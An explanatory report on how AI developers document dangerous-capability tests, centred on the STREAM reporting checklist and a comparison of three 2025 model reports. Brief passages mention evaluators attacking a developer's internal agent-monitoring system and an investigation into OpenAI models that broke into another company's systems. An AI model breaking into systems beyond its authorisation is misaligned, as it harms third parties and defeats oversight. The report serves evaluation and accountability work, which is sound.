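# Common Reporting Practices for AI Capability Evaluations: What Developers Can Learn from Each Other's Model Reports, and the Role of Third-Party Evaluators

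## What model reports are and who tests the models

A model report, also called a model card or system card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found. Reports on the most capable models, called frontier models, usually include dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon.

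Developers report the same test differently. Between April and June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a report on a new flagship model (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and each had run a version of the same virology test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the three reports. Google gave confidence intervals, which show how far a score might shift by chance, but left out the human expert score, so readers could compare the model with other Gemini models but not with human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert score but left out confidence intervals, so readers could not tell how much of the gap between model and experts was due to chance. Neither omission seems to have protected sensitive information, since a competitor had published the same kind of figure.

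### From a two-page card to a release document

Model reports began as records of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a January 2019 conference, proposed that every released machine learning model come with one. The paper addressed unequal error rates rather than catastrophic risks. Researchers had found that commercial face analysis systems already in use made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. A model card would have nine headings, including intended use, training data and known caveats, and would break results down by group (age, sex, skin type and combinations of these). The two worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. The cards were meant to help engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions judge whether the model suited a given purpose.

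The document has kept its name but grown much larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills, alignment and the model's own welfare.

Developers now use these documents chiefly to justify a release. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and found that the model did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. These levels come from the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached "Critical", a higher level, in cybersecurity, and describes the extra protections the company added before release. In both cases OpenAI measured the model against a rule it had already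 written, and outsiders could at least partly check whether it had followed that rule.

Governments and the public are the other audience. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that thorough documentation helps governments and outside experts avoid both too much and too little caution, and gives them time to prepare for abilities that models do not have yet. Some developers have also promised governments that they would publish reports. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report in late March 2025, critics accused it of breaking commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Legal duties now apply too. Anthropic engages outside testers under a compliance framework that covers California's frontier AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

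A developer's reporting on a model may be spread across several documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) provides "essential information" and says that a detailed technical report will follow, once per model family. For the next generation, Google covered severe risks in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models. These documents also change after publication. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions within three weeks of launch because it had misconfigured the original test. A fair comparison of two developers therefore has to state which documents and versions it covers.

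### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To illustrate the steps, suppose the feared event were a complete beginner running a professional bakery.

Testers start from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and which AI abilities would help. Our beginner can buy flour and an oven but gets stuck when a batch fails, so the ability to test is troubleshooting. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, insists on this starting point in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, because nobody can translate a score into a level of risk without a worked-out path to harm. The threat model also affects how testers word their questions to the model, which should sound like a novice's if the feared person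 is a novice.

Next comes the task. One item might read:

> A baker stirs dried yeast into water at 75 °C, adds flour and salt, kneads for ten minutes and leaves the dough in a warm room. Three hours later it has not risen. What went wrong, and what should the baker change?

A benchmark might hold a hundred items such as "The hot water killed the yeast, and the baker should start again with lukewarm water." In ChemBio (chemical and biological misuse) testing, the items are usually stand-ins, because asking a model to carry out the real task would be dangerous. The testers then have to show that performance on the stand-ins reflects the ability they are worried about.

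A model's score depends as much on how hard the testers try as on what they ask. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget they use to draw out an ability, and the harness is the software around the model that supplies these. A model that misses the yeast question on one quick try may answer it correctly with a search tool and five attempts. It may also refuse to answer because of its safety training, and a refusal looks the same as ignorance in the final score. Evaluators therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The AI Security Institute uses prompt design, extra training, added software and attempts to break safeguards, but concedes that it is still a long way from showing what a determined user could extract. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same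 questions they later score.

Scoring is simple for multiple choice. An open question needs a rubric, with perhaps one point for spotting the hot water and one for the remedy. A second AI model often does the marking, ideally after the testers have compared its marks with those of human experts. Careful testers also run validity checks for leaked answers, shortcuts, refusals and broken items, which would make the score measure something else.

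A score of 70% needs a comparison. It is alarming if professional bakers score 40%, but much less so if they score 95%. The bakers' score is called the human baseline, and how useful it is depends on who the people were, how long they had, whether they could search the internet and whether they had any reason to try.

The last step is to draw a conclusion, preferably by comparing the results with a threshold chosen beforehand. The AI Security Institute drafts its methods and the expected form of its results before it gets access to a model, partly because time is short. Its lightest round of automated tests takes a few days. The most thorough round takes several weeks and adds expert red teaming, in which specialists freely probe the model to see whether it will give dangerous help, and sometimes uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI.

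Anthropic's 2026 card contains a chain of this kind. The threat model is a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. One of the tests is the virology test from 2025. The card gives both an expert baseline and confidence intervals for this test, which none of the three 2025 reports did. Because refusals lowered scores, Anthropic took some results in this group from an earlier helpful-only version of the model. It had decided to treat any score at or above the experts' average of 0.221 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Even so, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" have crossed the capability threshold, and applied safeguards as though it had. That seems reasonable to me, because questions about laboratory work cover a small part of what making a weapon takes.

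### Who runs the tests

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, classify testers by how independent they are from the developer. First-party evaluators work in-house, second-party evaluators have a contract with the developer, and third-party evaluators have no such contract. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp.

In-house teams do most of the testing, as Anthropic acknowledges for its own 2026 models. They have the fullest access to the model and know it best, but they also work for a company that wants to launch it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

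Developers invite or pay outside organisations to test their models. METR, a research group that specialises in what AI systems can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer sets the terms whether or not it pays its evaluators. Payment creates a conflict of interest, and unpaid evaluators can still face limits on what they may publish.

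Government institutes are hard to place on the scale. The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States do not sell their services to developers, and they can draw on national security knowledge that private testers lack. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' pre-release tests with finding problems that developers then fixed. But the institutes still depend on developers for access to a helpful-only model and internal results, and for enough time to test.

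Researchers who have no contract with the developer are the most independent testers, but they usually have the least access. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists their advantages: far more people, a wider range of expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest and quick responses to new problems. They also face legal risk, because a developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

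Most writing on frontier AI uses "third-party evaluator" more loosely than this scale does, to mean any organisation outside the developer that tests its model or checks its claims, with or without a contract. This loose sense doesn't specify who paid or who could block publication. It also covers two different jobs. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true. The audits they propose would do both, with deep access to non-public information.

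That access has been scarce. According to the same paper, at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary customers had, a few got more under confidential contracts, and some system cards did not name the outside testers at all. Developers have since begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The heads of both developers have since committed to hosting such evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues are wary, because the developers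 still choose the evaluators and disputes over publication have already begun. An embedded evaluator can find things that no outsider would and still be unable to publish them.

### Good tests, good reports and safe models

Readers can easily mistake a dangerous capability score for a safety rating. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of them in Mythos for users it has vetted. Their underlying abilities are the same, but the risk depends on who has access and what the safeguards block. A low score doesn't guarantee safety either, because much can go wrong in elicitation. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent tests to certify any system as safe.

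A test's quality is separate from how well its developer reports it. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The test is weak, but Anthropic reported it well. Anthropic warned readers that the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not, and it intends to drop the test. In the virology results of 2025, each developer ran a serious test but left out a number that readers needed.

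Reporting quality depends on whether a reader can tell what the testers did and found. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a checklist for ChemBio benchmark results that they first published in August 2025, to assess only this. They explicitly exclude the quality of the tests and of the conclusions about risk. A developer could therefore do well on the checklist by honestly describing a poor test. Outside experts can still use a full description to spot a poor test, which they couldn't do from a score alone.

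## The STREAM checklist for reporting capability tests

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists 28 criteria for what a developer should publish about its ChemBio benchmarks. Seth Donoughe, one of the eight people who wrote it, also helped design the virology test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran in 2025, and three of the others later compared those companies' reports.

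### Where the checklist came from

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and concluded that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. The company had not finished its laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti (2024) asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether the model clearly failed it. A test would support OpenAI's conclusion only if both answers were yes, and none of the three met that condition. Righetti could not tell whether the model was "high" risk by OpenAI's definition, and was not sure that OpenAI could either.

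Righetti's checklist for that analysis became the basis of STREAM. Three lead authors independently extended it, adding items based on faults they had noticed in recent model reports and details that had helped them interpret a test. They merged their drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two model reports using a near-final version, and the team clarified the wording in response.

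McCaslin and colleagues set four goals before drafting the checklist. They wanted to prevent superficial compliance, so they preferred concrete questions, such as whether anyone had independently checked the answer key, to vague ones about how a test was developed. They also wanted reporting to take little effort beyond running a rigorous test. Developers should not have to publish hazardous or proprietary information, and different graders should reach similar grades.

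These goals sometimes conflict. Expert readers want to know exactly how testers drew out a model's abilities, but so do attackers and competitors. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details without penalty if an independent party checks them and publicly confirms having done so. They also consulted people, including some familiar with testing at the major AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria these people flagged as sensitive. The list therefore already reflects some of what developers were likely to accept.

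The 2025 version, v1, still seems to be the only one. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues described it as the latest and expected later changes, but McCaslin and colleagues' page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes only the ChemBio standard.

### What the criteria require

The criteria fall into six categories, and some criteria are alternatives to each other. For instance, a multiple-choice test doesn't need anyone to grade it, and a developer must either describe its human baseline or explain why it has none.

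| Category | All criteria | Criteria for a multiple-choice test with a human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 3 | 3 |
| Performance | 3 | 3 |
| Baselines | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretation | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 20 |

Open-ended tests have three extra criteria about the grader, and tests without a human baseline have one fewer criterion, so the total is usually between 19 and 23.

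Each criterion has a "minimum" and further details for "full credit". A report earns half a point for meeting the entire minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details. If any part of the minimum is missing, the report earns nothing for that criterion.

**Threat relevance** concerns why a test matters. The developer describes its threat model, gives at least one sample question with an answer, and explains how much a score can prove. For this last item, the developer must at least say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, or say that the test plays no part in the risk assessment. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. Such a score is a "rule-in" threshold if scoring above it is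 strong evidence of the ability, or a "rule-out" threshold if scoring below it is strong evidence that the ability is absent.

Without these details, readers may find any low score reassuring. One of the three tests in the o1-preview report, Cloning Scenarios, consists of tricky questions about copying and combining DNA. Its designers wanted to know whether models could help professional biologists with new research. As Righetti pointed out, a model could fail it and still be quite useful to a novice. Sample questions help readers spot such mismatches, especially when the test is private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described 33 unpublished questions on bioweapons knowledge, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

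**Test construction and grading** has the most criteria. For every test, the developer must state how many questions it used, what form the answers took, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked open-ended answers, the developer describes who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If an AI model marked them, the developer identifies the model, describes its instructions and reports whether anyone checked its marks. To meet the minimum for that check, the developer must say whether it compared the AI's marks with those of human experts or another AI marker, and describe any experts. For full credit, it must also report a measure of agreement and say whether the comparison covered all the answers or a sample. The check matters partly because AI markers can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more generously.

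The answer format can affect whether a newer model appears better than an older one. In OpenAI's version of the virology test, models had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. In the harder version that the test's designers recommend, models must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

Knowing the number of questions can also help readers spot odd results. On Cloning Scenarios, which has 41 questions, four of the five results OpenAI published were exactly 39.4%, and Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. A single run of 41 questions can't produce that figure, because 16 right answers make 39.0% and 17 make 41.5%. Thirteen right answers out of 33 do make 39.4%, so OpenAI may have used only part of the test, or it may have averaged several runs. STREAM requires developers to report both the number of questions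 used and the number in the full test, which would help readers tell which explanation is right.

Errors in the answer key are harder for outsiders to spot. Righetti noted that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, were error-free. If a weapons-related test had similar faults, a score of 69% might already match that of human experts.

**Elicitation** has three criteria: which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get round them, and what testers did to draw out the model's full ability. To meet the minimum for the third, a report must briefly describe the prompts, the sampling strategy (such as taking the best of five answers), the tools, the harness and any extra training. For full credit, it must give enough detail for readers to judge the elicitation effort, including how testers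 designed the prompts, the limits on time or computing, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

A low score may reflect how a model was tested rather than what it can do. OpenAI's main graph for ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, showed a near-final version of o1-preview scoring 74.5%, while the final model scored 81%. The harness, meaning the software and tools a model is tested with, can make a much bigger difference. Several months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a Google security team gave it specialised debugging tools and raised its score on a cyberattack benchmark from about 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise a score. On two ChemBio tests, o1 did better with its safety training than without it, possibly because the extra training that stops a model refusing also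 makes it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

The **performance** criteria cover the score, its uncertainty and any results under other test conditions. The minimum requirement for uncertainty is a confidence interval or similar measure. For full credit, the developer must also state how many times it ran the test and write out the figures, so that readers need not estimate them from a graph. An average alone can hide the most worrying result. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for a fictional model, the average is 47.3% and the best run 68.8%. The best run may deserve more attention, because a single dangerous answer could be enough to do harm.

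**Baselines** give readers something to compare the score with. A developer with a human baseline must describe the participants, their scores and the conditions in which they took the test. At minimum, the description of the conditions must state how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, it must also state how long they actually took and what reason they had to try hard. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

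A missing baseline can conceal how a model compares with experts. OpenAI reported o1-preview's 81% on ProtocolQA without an expert score, although the test's designers had published a score of about 79% for experts with access to Google. A model that OpenAI judged unable to replace laboratory skills had therefore matched experts on a test of those skills. If the participants were rushed or bored, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Tests also differ in whom they count as experts. ProtocolQA's designers used scientists with doctorates, whereas the creator of BioLP-bench, a similar test, reported in a comment on Righetti's article using graduate students for lack of money.

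Another drawback of comparing a model only with its predecessors is that each new model may look like a small improvement, even as the series passes a level that ought to cause alarm.

**Interpretation** applies once to a whole report. The developer states its conclusion and the evidence behind it, what would have changed that conclusion, how capabilities might grow over the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The minimum for the second item is to describe what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. For full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider, so that readers can see whether it changed its standard after getting the results.

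The forecast makes readers less likely to treat a release-day result as permanent. Anthropic found that Claude 3 did not trigger any of its hard CBRN tests, but estimated a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one within three months as people learned to use it better. OpenAI's o1-preview report had no such estimate.

### Adding up the points

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. They also supply a three-page fill-in-the-blank template for developers. One part covers matters common to all the tests, such as threat models, model versions and overall conclusions, and the other covers each test separately.

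A report's total score can mislead because every criterion has the same weight. A report loses one point for omitting the number of questions and one for omitting how long staff had to consider the results, although readers need the number of questions more to interpret a test score. A report could earn 18 points out of 20 and still lack the two facts readers most need.

Developers can also get full credit on some criteria by disclosing that they didn't do the work. A developer that didn't check its AI grader against anyone can explain why, and one that registered nothing in advance can say so, provided that it meets the rest of the criterion. This is consistent with a standard about disclosure, but full credit doesn't mean that the developer followed good practice.

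Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped to write STREAM, found that applying it still took subjective judgement. The STREAM paper is also inconsistent about how to grade the reporting of results under other test conditions. Under its main text, a developer gets full credit for reporting these results clearly or explaining why it tried no other conditions. The detailed grading table at the end instead requires the developer to confirm whether it has published the highest score it obtained and to disclose whether it checked for leaked answers. Two careful graders could therefore give the same report different marks depending on which part they followed.

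### A worked example

Suppose a developer states in advance that a score below 60% on a 48-question test would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. It then reports that its model averaged 55% over ten runs and concludes that the model lacks this ability.

The 48 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that testers could have asked. Treat them as independent, and assume for now that ten runs of the same questions are worth no more than one. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

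√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 14 points. It therefore runs from 41% to 69%, and the threshold of 60% lies well inside it. A model that could answer exactly 60% of all such questions would score 55% or lower on a test of this size about a quarter of the time.

So the result doesn't rule the ability out. With 48 questions, the model would have to get 22 (46%) or fewer right for the whole interval to fall below 60%. If it kept scoring 55%, the developer would need about 380 questions.

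A reader can work all this out from three items on the checklist: the number of questions, the score, and the threshold. Even if the developer doesn't report a confidence interval, the reader can calculate a rough one from the score and the number of questions. Without the number of questions, the reader can't tell whether a score of 55% came from 48 questions or 4,800. If the developer doesn't disclose when it chose the threshold, the reader can't rule out that it picked 60% after seeing the model score 55%.

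The assumption about the ten runs is accurate for a model that gets the same questions right every time, because repeating those questions reveals nothing about how it would do on others. For a less consistent model, extra runs do narrow the interval somewhat. But a printed interval can mislead if the developer measures only how much the score varied between runs and ignores the choice of questions. McCaslin and colleagues let developers choose the measure. In their sample text, a fictional model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, which is about what the variation between runs alone would produce. An interval of that width around 55% would end at 60.2%. With a slightly steadier model, it would end below 60%, and the developer would appear to have ruled the ability out. STREAM would be more useful here if it required developers to state which sources of chance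 their interval covers.

Other criteria address uncertainty that a score's confidence interval doesn't capture. In the sample text, the 60% threshold is the average score of science undergraduates. That average has its own margin of error, which depends on how many students took the test. In another sample passage, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of about ten points either way. Elicitation also affects the score. In a sample table, a better harness raises the fictional model's score by 5.3 points, and a gain of that size would lift our model from 55% to just over 60%.

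### What the checklist leaves out

Only information in the model report counts toward STREAM. If a benchmark's designers have published an expert score and the developer doesn't repeat it, the developer gets no credit. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place, so that nothing important gets lost. Righetti's experience with another OpenAI test, which used long biology questions, supports this rule. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o. In September it reported that GPT-4o by itself scored about 0%, but gave no human scores. Righetti had to assemble these figures from several sources, and still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the questions or the marking in between.

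But developers increasingly spread their evidence over several documents. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* builds on a separate safety report for the original Muse Spark. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a model that supports biological research, omits results outside biology because the model's other abilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's. SecureBio, which designed the virology test and assesses models before release, has published reports independently of developers. A strict grader would ignore anything that appeared only in the earlier or outside reports, even if the developer linked to them. This rule makes sense for an expert score, which a developer can repeat in one sentence. For long sets of results, a link to a fixed version of the other document would be nearly as useful to readers.

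McCaslin and colleagues restricted STREAM to ChemBio benchmarks partly because they had limited time and capacity and wanted the first version to be easy to use. They also thought that red teaming and uplift studies raise other problems. In an uplift study, for example, people in the group without AI might consult a chatbot after hours, or one participant might contaminate equipment that others then use. The scored criteria don't cover such studies, but an appendix gives provisional advice on them and refers readers to the reporting rules for clinical trials.

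This is a serious gap, because evidence other than benchmarks may decide a risk rating. In the sample text for the interpretation category, an uplift study is the "primary evidence", red teaming is "important", and the two named benchmarks are only "supporting" or "minor". A developer could report its benchmarks perfectly and say almost nothing about how it ran the study that decided the rating. The standard also doesn't cover cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level.

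NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, similarly limits the scope of its best-practice document. The document excludes red teaming, as well as agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which STREAM covers in five criteria.

Because STREAM grades only disclosure, a flawed test can earn full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. A busy official may still read a high score as approval of the test. Full disclosure also does not always reveal a test's flaws. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench are both meant to measure skill with laboratory protocols. BioLP-bench's creator noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got similar scores on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%), while GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench (17% against 7.1%). The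 reason was unknown, and a complete report on either test alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

Still, marking down developers for weak tests could discourage them from describing those tests. Righetti could criticise OpenAI in detail only because it had published so much, and noted that other companies' claims were harder to check. Judging reporting separately from test quality at least gives credit to a developer that exposes its work to criticism.

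Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, object to checklists on more practical grounds. They argue that filling in forms by hand repeats work already done for model reports, produces records that are hard to compare, and has never caught on widely. Their alternative is software that automatically collects published results and covers more than 5,800 models and 600 benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect the burden to be small, since a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria. Software also can't collect what developers never publish. Reuel and colleagues rely on separate registers to record decisions made before a test, such as commitments about how to run it, while STREAM asks developers to disclose in the model report whether they set their thresholds in advance.

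## The case for developers copying each other's best reporting

In October 2025, two months after STREAM came out, Reed and colleagues checked how much of its 28-item list three AI developers had been publishing before it existed. At least one developer had published most of the details, at least in part, but no single company had published them all. This suggests that the list, though written by outsiders, mostly asks for information that companies are able to publish. The main recommendation was that developers copy each other's reporting practices.

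### How the comparison worked

Reed and colleagues chose the reports on OpenAI's o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). To be eligible, a report had to be public, describe a frontier model, contain information relevant to STREAM, and come from a company that had voluntarily committed to testing for ChemBio risk. For practical reasons, they limited the selection to three reports, one per company.

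Reed and colleagues rated the late June version of Google's report. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called the first version, from April, "meager".

"Common Reporting Practices for AI Capability Evaluations" separately rated 13 sets of benchmark results across the three reports: four from OpenAI, six from Anthropic and three from Google. It left out uplift studies and red teaming, which STREAM doesn't cover.

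For most of the tests, two of the three researchers worked through the criteria independently, recording the passage and a short reason behind each judgement. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They sent the results to each company's safety team, invited objections, and considered these before finalizing the ratings. Because time was short, only one researcher did the first round on Google's report, but all three went through it at the meeting.

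"Common Reporting Practices for AI Capability Evaluations" then identifies the "best current practice" for each criterion, meaning the highest rating that any test in the three reports received.

### What developers were already publishing

At least one report met STREAM's minimum on 16 of 23 criteria. Reports earned full credit on eight of those 16, but no report earned more than partial credit on the other eight. No report met the minimum on the remaining seven criteria.

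Reed and colleagues don't explain why they count 23 criteria when STREAM has 28. The likely reason is that some of the 28 are alternatives, so at most 23 can apply to any one test.

No single test came close to 16:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
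| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and WMDP (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |
| Best current practice | Highest rating on each criterion | 16 of 23 |

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology research, and ProtocolQA is one part of it. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is another public multiple-choice set.

Reed and colleagues may have swapped two of these totals. They list 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA and 23 for Anthropic's LAB-Bench tests. By STREAM's rules, all 23 should apply to OpenAI's version, because it was open-ended and had a human baseline, and only 20 to Anthropic's tests, because they were multiple choice. This makes little difference, since both met 11 criteria.

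The virology test makes the scatter easiest to see, because all three companies ran it. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or something similar. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test is meant to capture know-how that scientists pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and yet they published different things about it:

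| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Pick one answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one answer |
| Human score | 40% | 22.1% | None |
| Labelled confidence interval | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question | No | No | No |

### Why copying should be easy

The argument that Reed and colleagues draw from this has four steps:

1. The companies face similar risks and run similar tests, and sometimes the same test.
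2. If one company has published a detail, then secrecy, competition and cost probably don't prevent the others from publishing the same detail.
3. Many of the missing details take little work to add.
4. So each company could noticeably improve its reports now, by adopting what its peers already include.

"Common Reporting Practices for AI Capability Evaluations" calls such improvements "low hanging fruit" and suggests using STREAM as a checklist, so that a company includes the same details for every test.

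Where two companies have run the same test, as with virology, it's hard to see what could be wrong with this.

The second step is weaker where the tests differ. OpenAI could describe its version of ProtocolQA freely because the original questions were already public and concern common laboratory methods. That doesn't prove that Anthropic could be equally open about private questions on biological weapons. Best current practice takes the highest rating across all the tests, so it may reflect a level of disclosure that is only possible for a harmless test.

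Most of the missing details seem easy to add. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results themselves, using figures from three publications. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only a few sentences on the virology test to give the size of the full set (279 questions), the number of questions the developer left out because they require images (172), and the experts' score on the rest (21.1%).

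But some details require work that a company may not have done. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company had 19 scientists with doctorates take its open-ended ProtocolQA test. A competitor can report the same kind of detail only if it runs a similar study. For a creative biology test, Anthropic reported that a human baseline was still in development and gave SecureBio's guess that experts would score about 10%. STREAM gives credit for explaining a missing baseline, so other developers without one could at least explain why.

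A human score can also mislead without its context. OpenAI compared its models with an "average" human score on the virology test, with "consensus" and median scores on ProtocolQA, and with "consensus" and 80th-percentile scores on a test of tacit knowledge. On that last test, nearly all of the models that OpenAI plotted beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the consensus baseline of 80%. If OpenAI had published only one of these two scores, readers would have formed opposite impressions depending on which one it chose.

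### How far copying would get them

A developer that matched best current practice on every criterion would earn eight full points and eight half points, for a total of 12 out of 23, or about 52%.

That would still be a large improvement for some companies. Google's best-reported tests met five criteria. At most four of the 23 criteria don't apply to those tests, so perfect copying would raise them to at least 12. OpenAI's ProtocolQA could rise from 11 to 16 at most. The more a company already reports, the less it would gain from copying the others.

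But McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks, and a report that copied the best existing reporting on each criterion would still fall short. It would have nothing on seven criteria and lack important details on eight more.

Twelve points may also be too high an estimate of what any one test could score. For most criteria, best current practice is the highest of up to 13 ratings, so one lenient rating is enough to count a criterion as met. The finding that nobody met the other seven is more reliable, because it would be wrong only if a test that met one of them was rated too harshly.

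Using peers as the standard also carries a risk. A developer that has matched its competitors can say it follows industry practice and may feel little pressure to go further, which would leave the seven unmet criteria unmet. Reed and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending that developers also work on the areas where all three reports were weak, although none of the three can serve as an example there.

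### Companies could also copy themselves

OpenAI's two totals, 11 of 20 and 8 of 22, come from the same report. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI stated that the test had 108 questions, explained why it made them open-ended, and noted that the human participants all had more than a year of laboratory experience. For the virology test, it gave a human average of 40% without describing the participants. For the long-form biorisk questions, it used an AI marker and checked the marker's agreement with a biosecurity expert, but gave no figure for how well they agreed.

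OpenAI explained how it calculates 95% confidence intervals and warned that its method can make them too narrow. But the virology results had no labelled interval, so readers could not apply this information to them.

Anthropic's reporting was also uneven. It reported Claude Opus 4's score in creative biology as 0.45 ± 0.08. It added that taking the best of 30 attempts at each question would raise the score to 0.81, but said it preferred the average because someone planning an attack couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. For the virology test, it published a graph without a margin of error.

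These internal gaps are, if anything, better evidence that reporting could easily be improved than the gaps between companies. A company might attribute its differences from a competitor to different lawyers, customers or views of what is hazardous, but it can't explain inconsistencies within its own report that way. Some of the unevenness probably arises because different teams and contractors run different tests under time pressure, in which case a checklist would help more than a competitor's example.

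### Google's missing expert scores

Reed and colleagues chose one gap from each report and tried to show how filling it would change a reader's understanding.

Google's graph compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six sets of questions, and the new model did somewhat better on each. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. From Google's graph alone, a reader might conclude that progress was steady and unremarkable.

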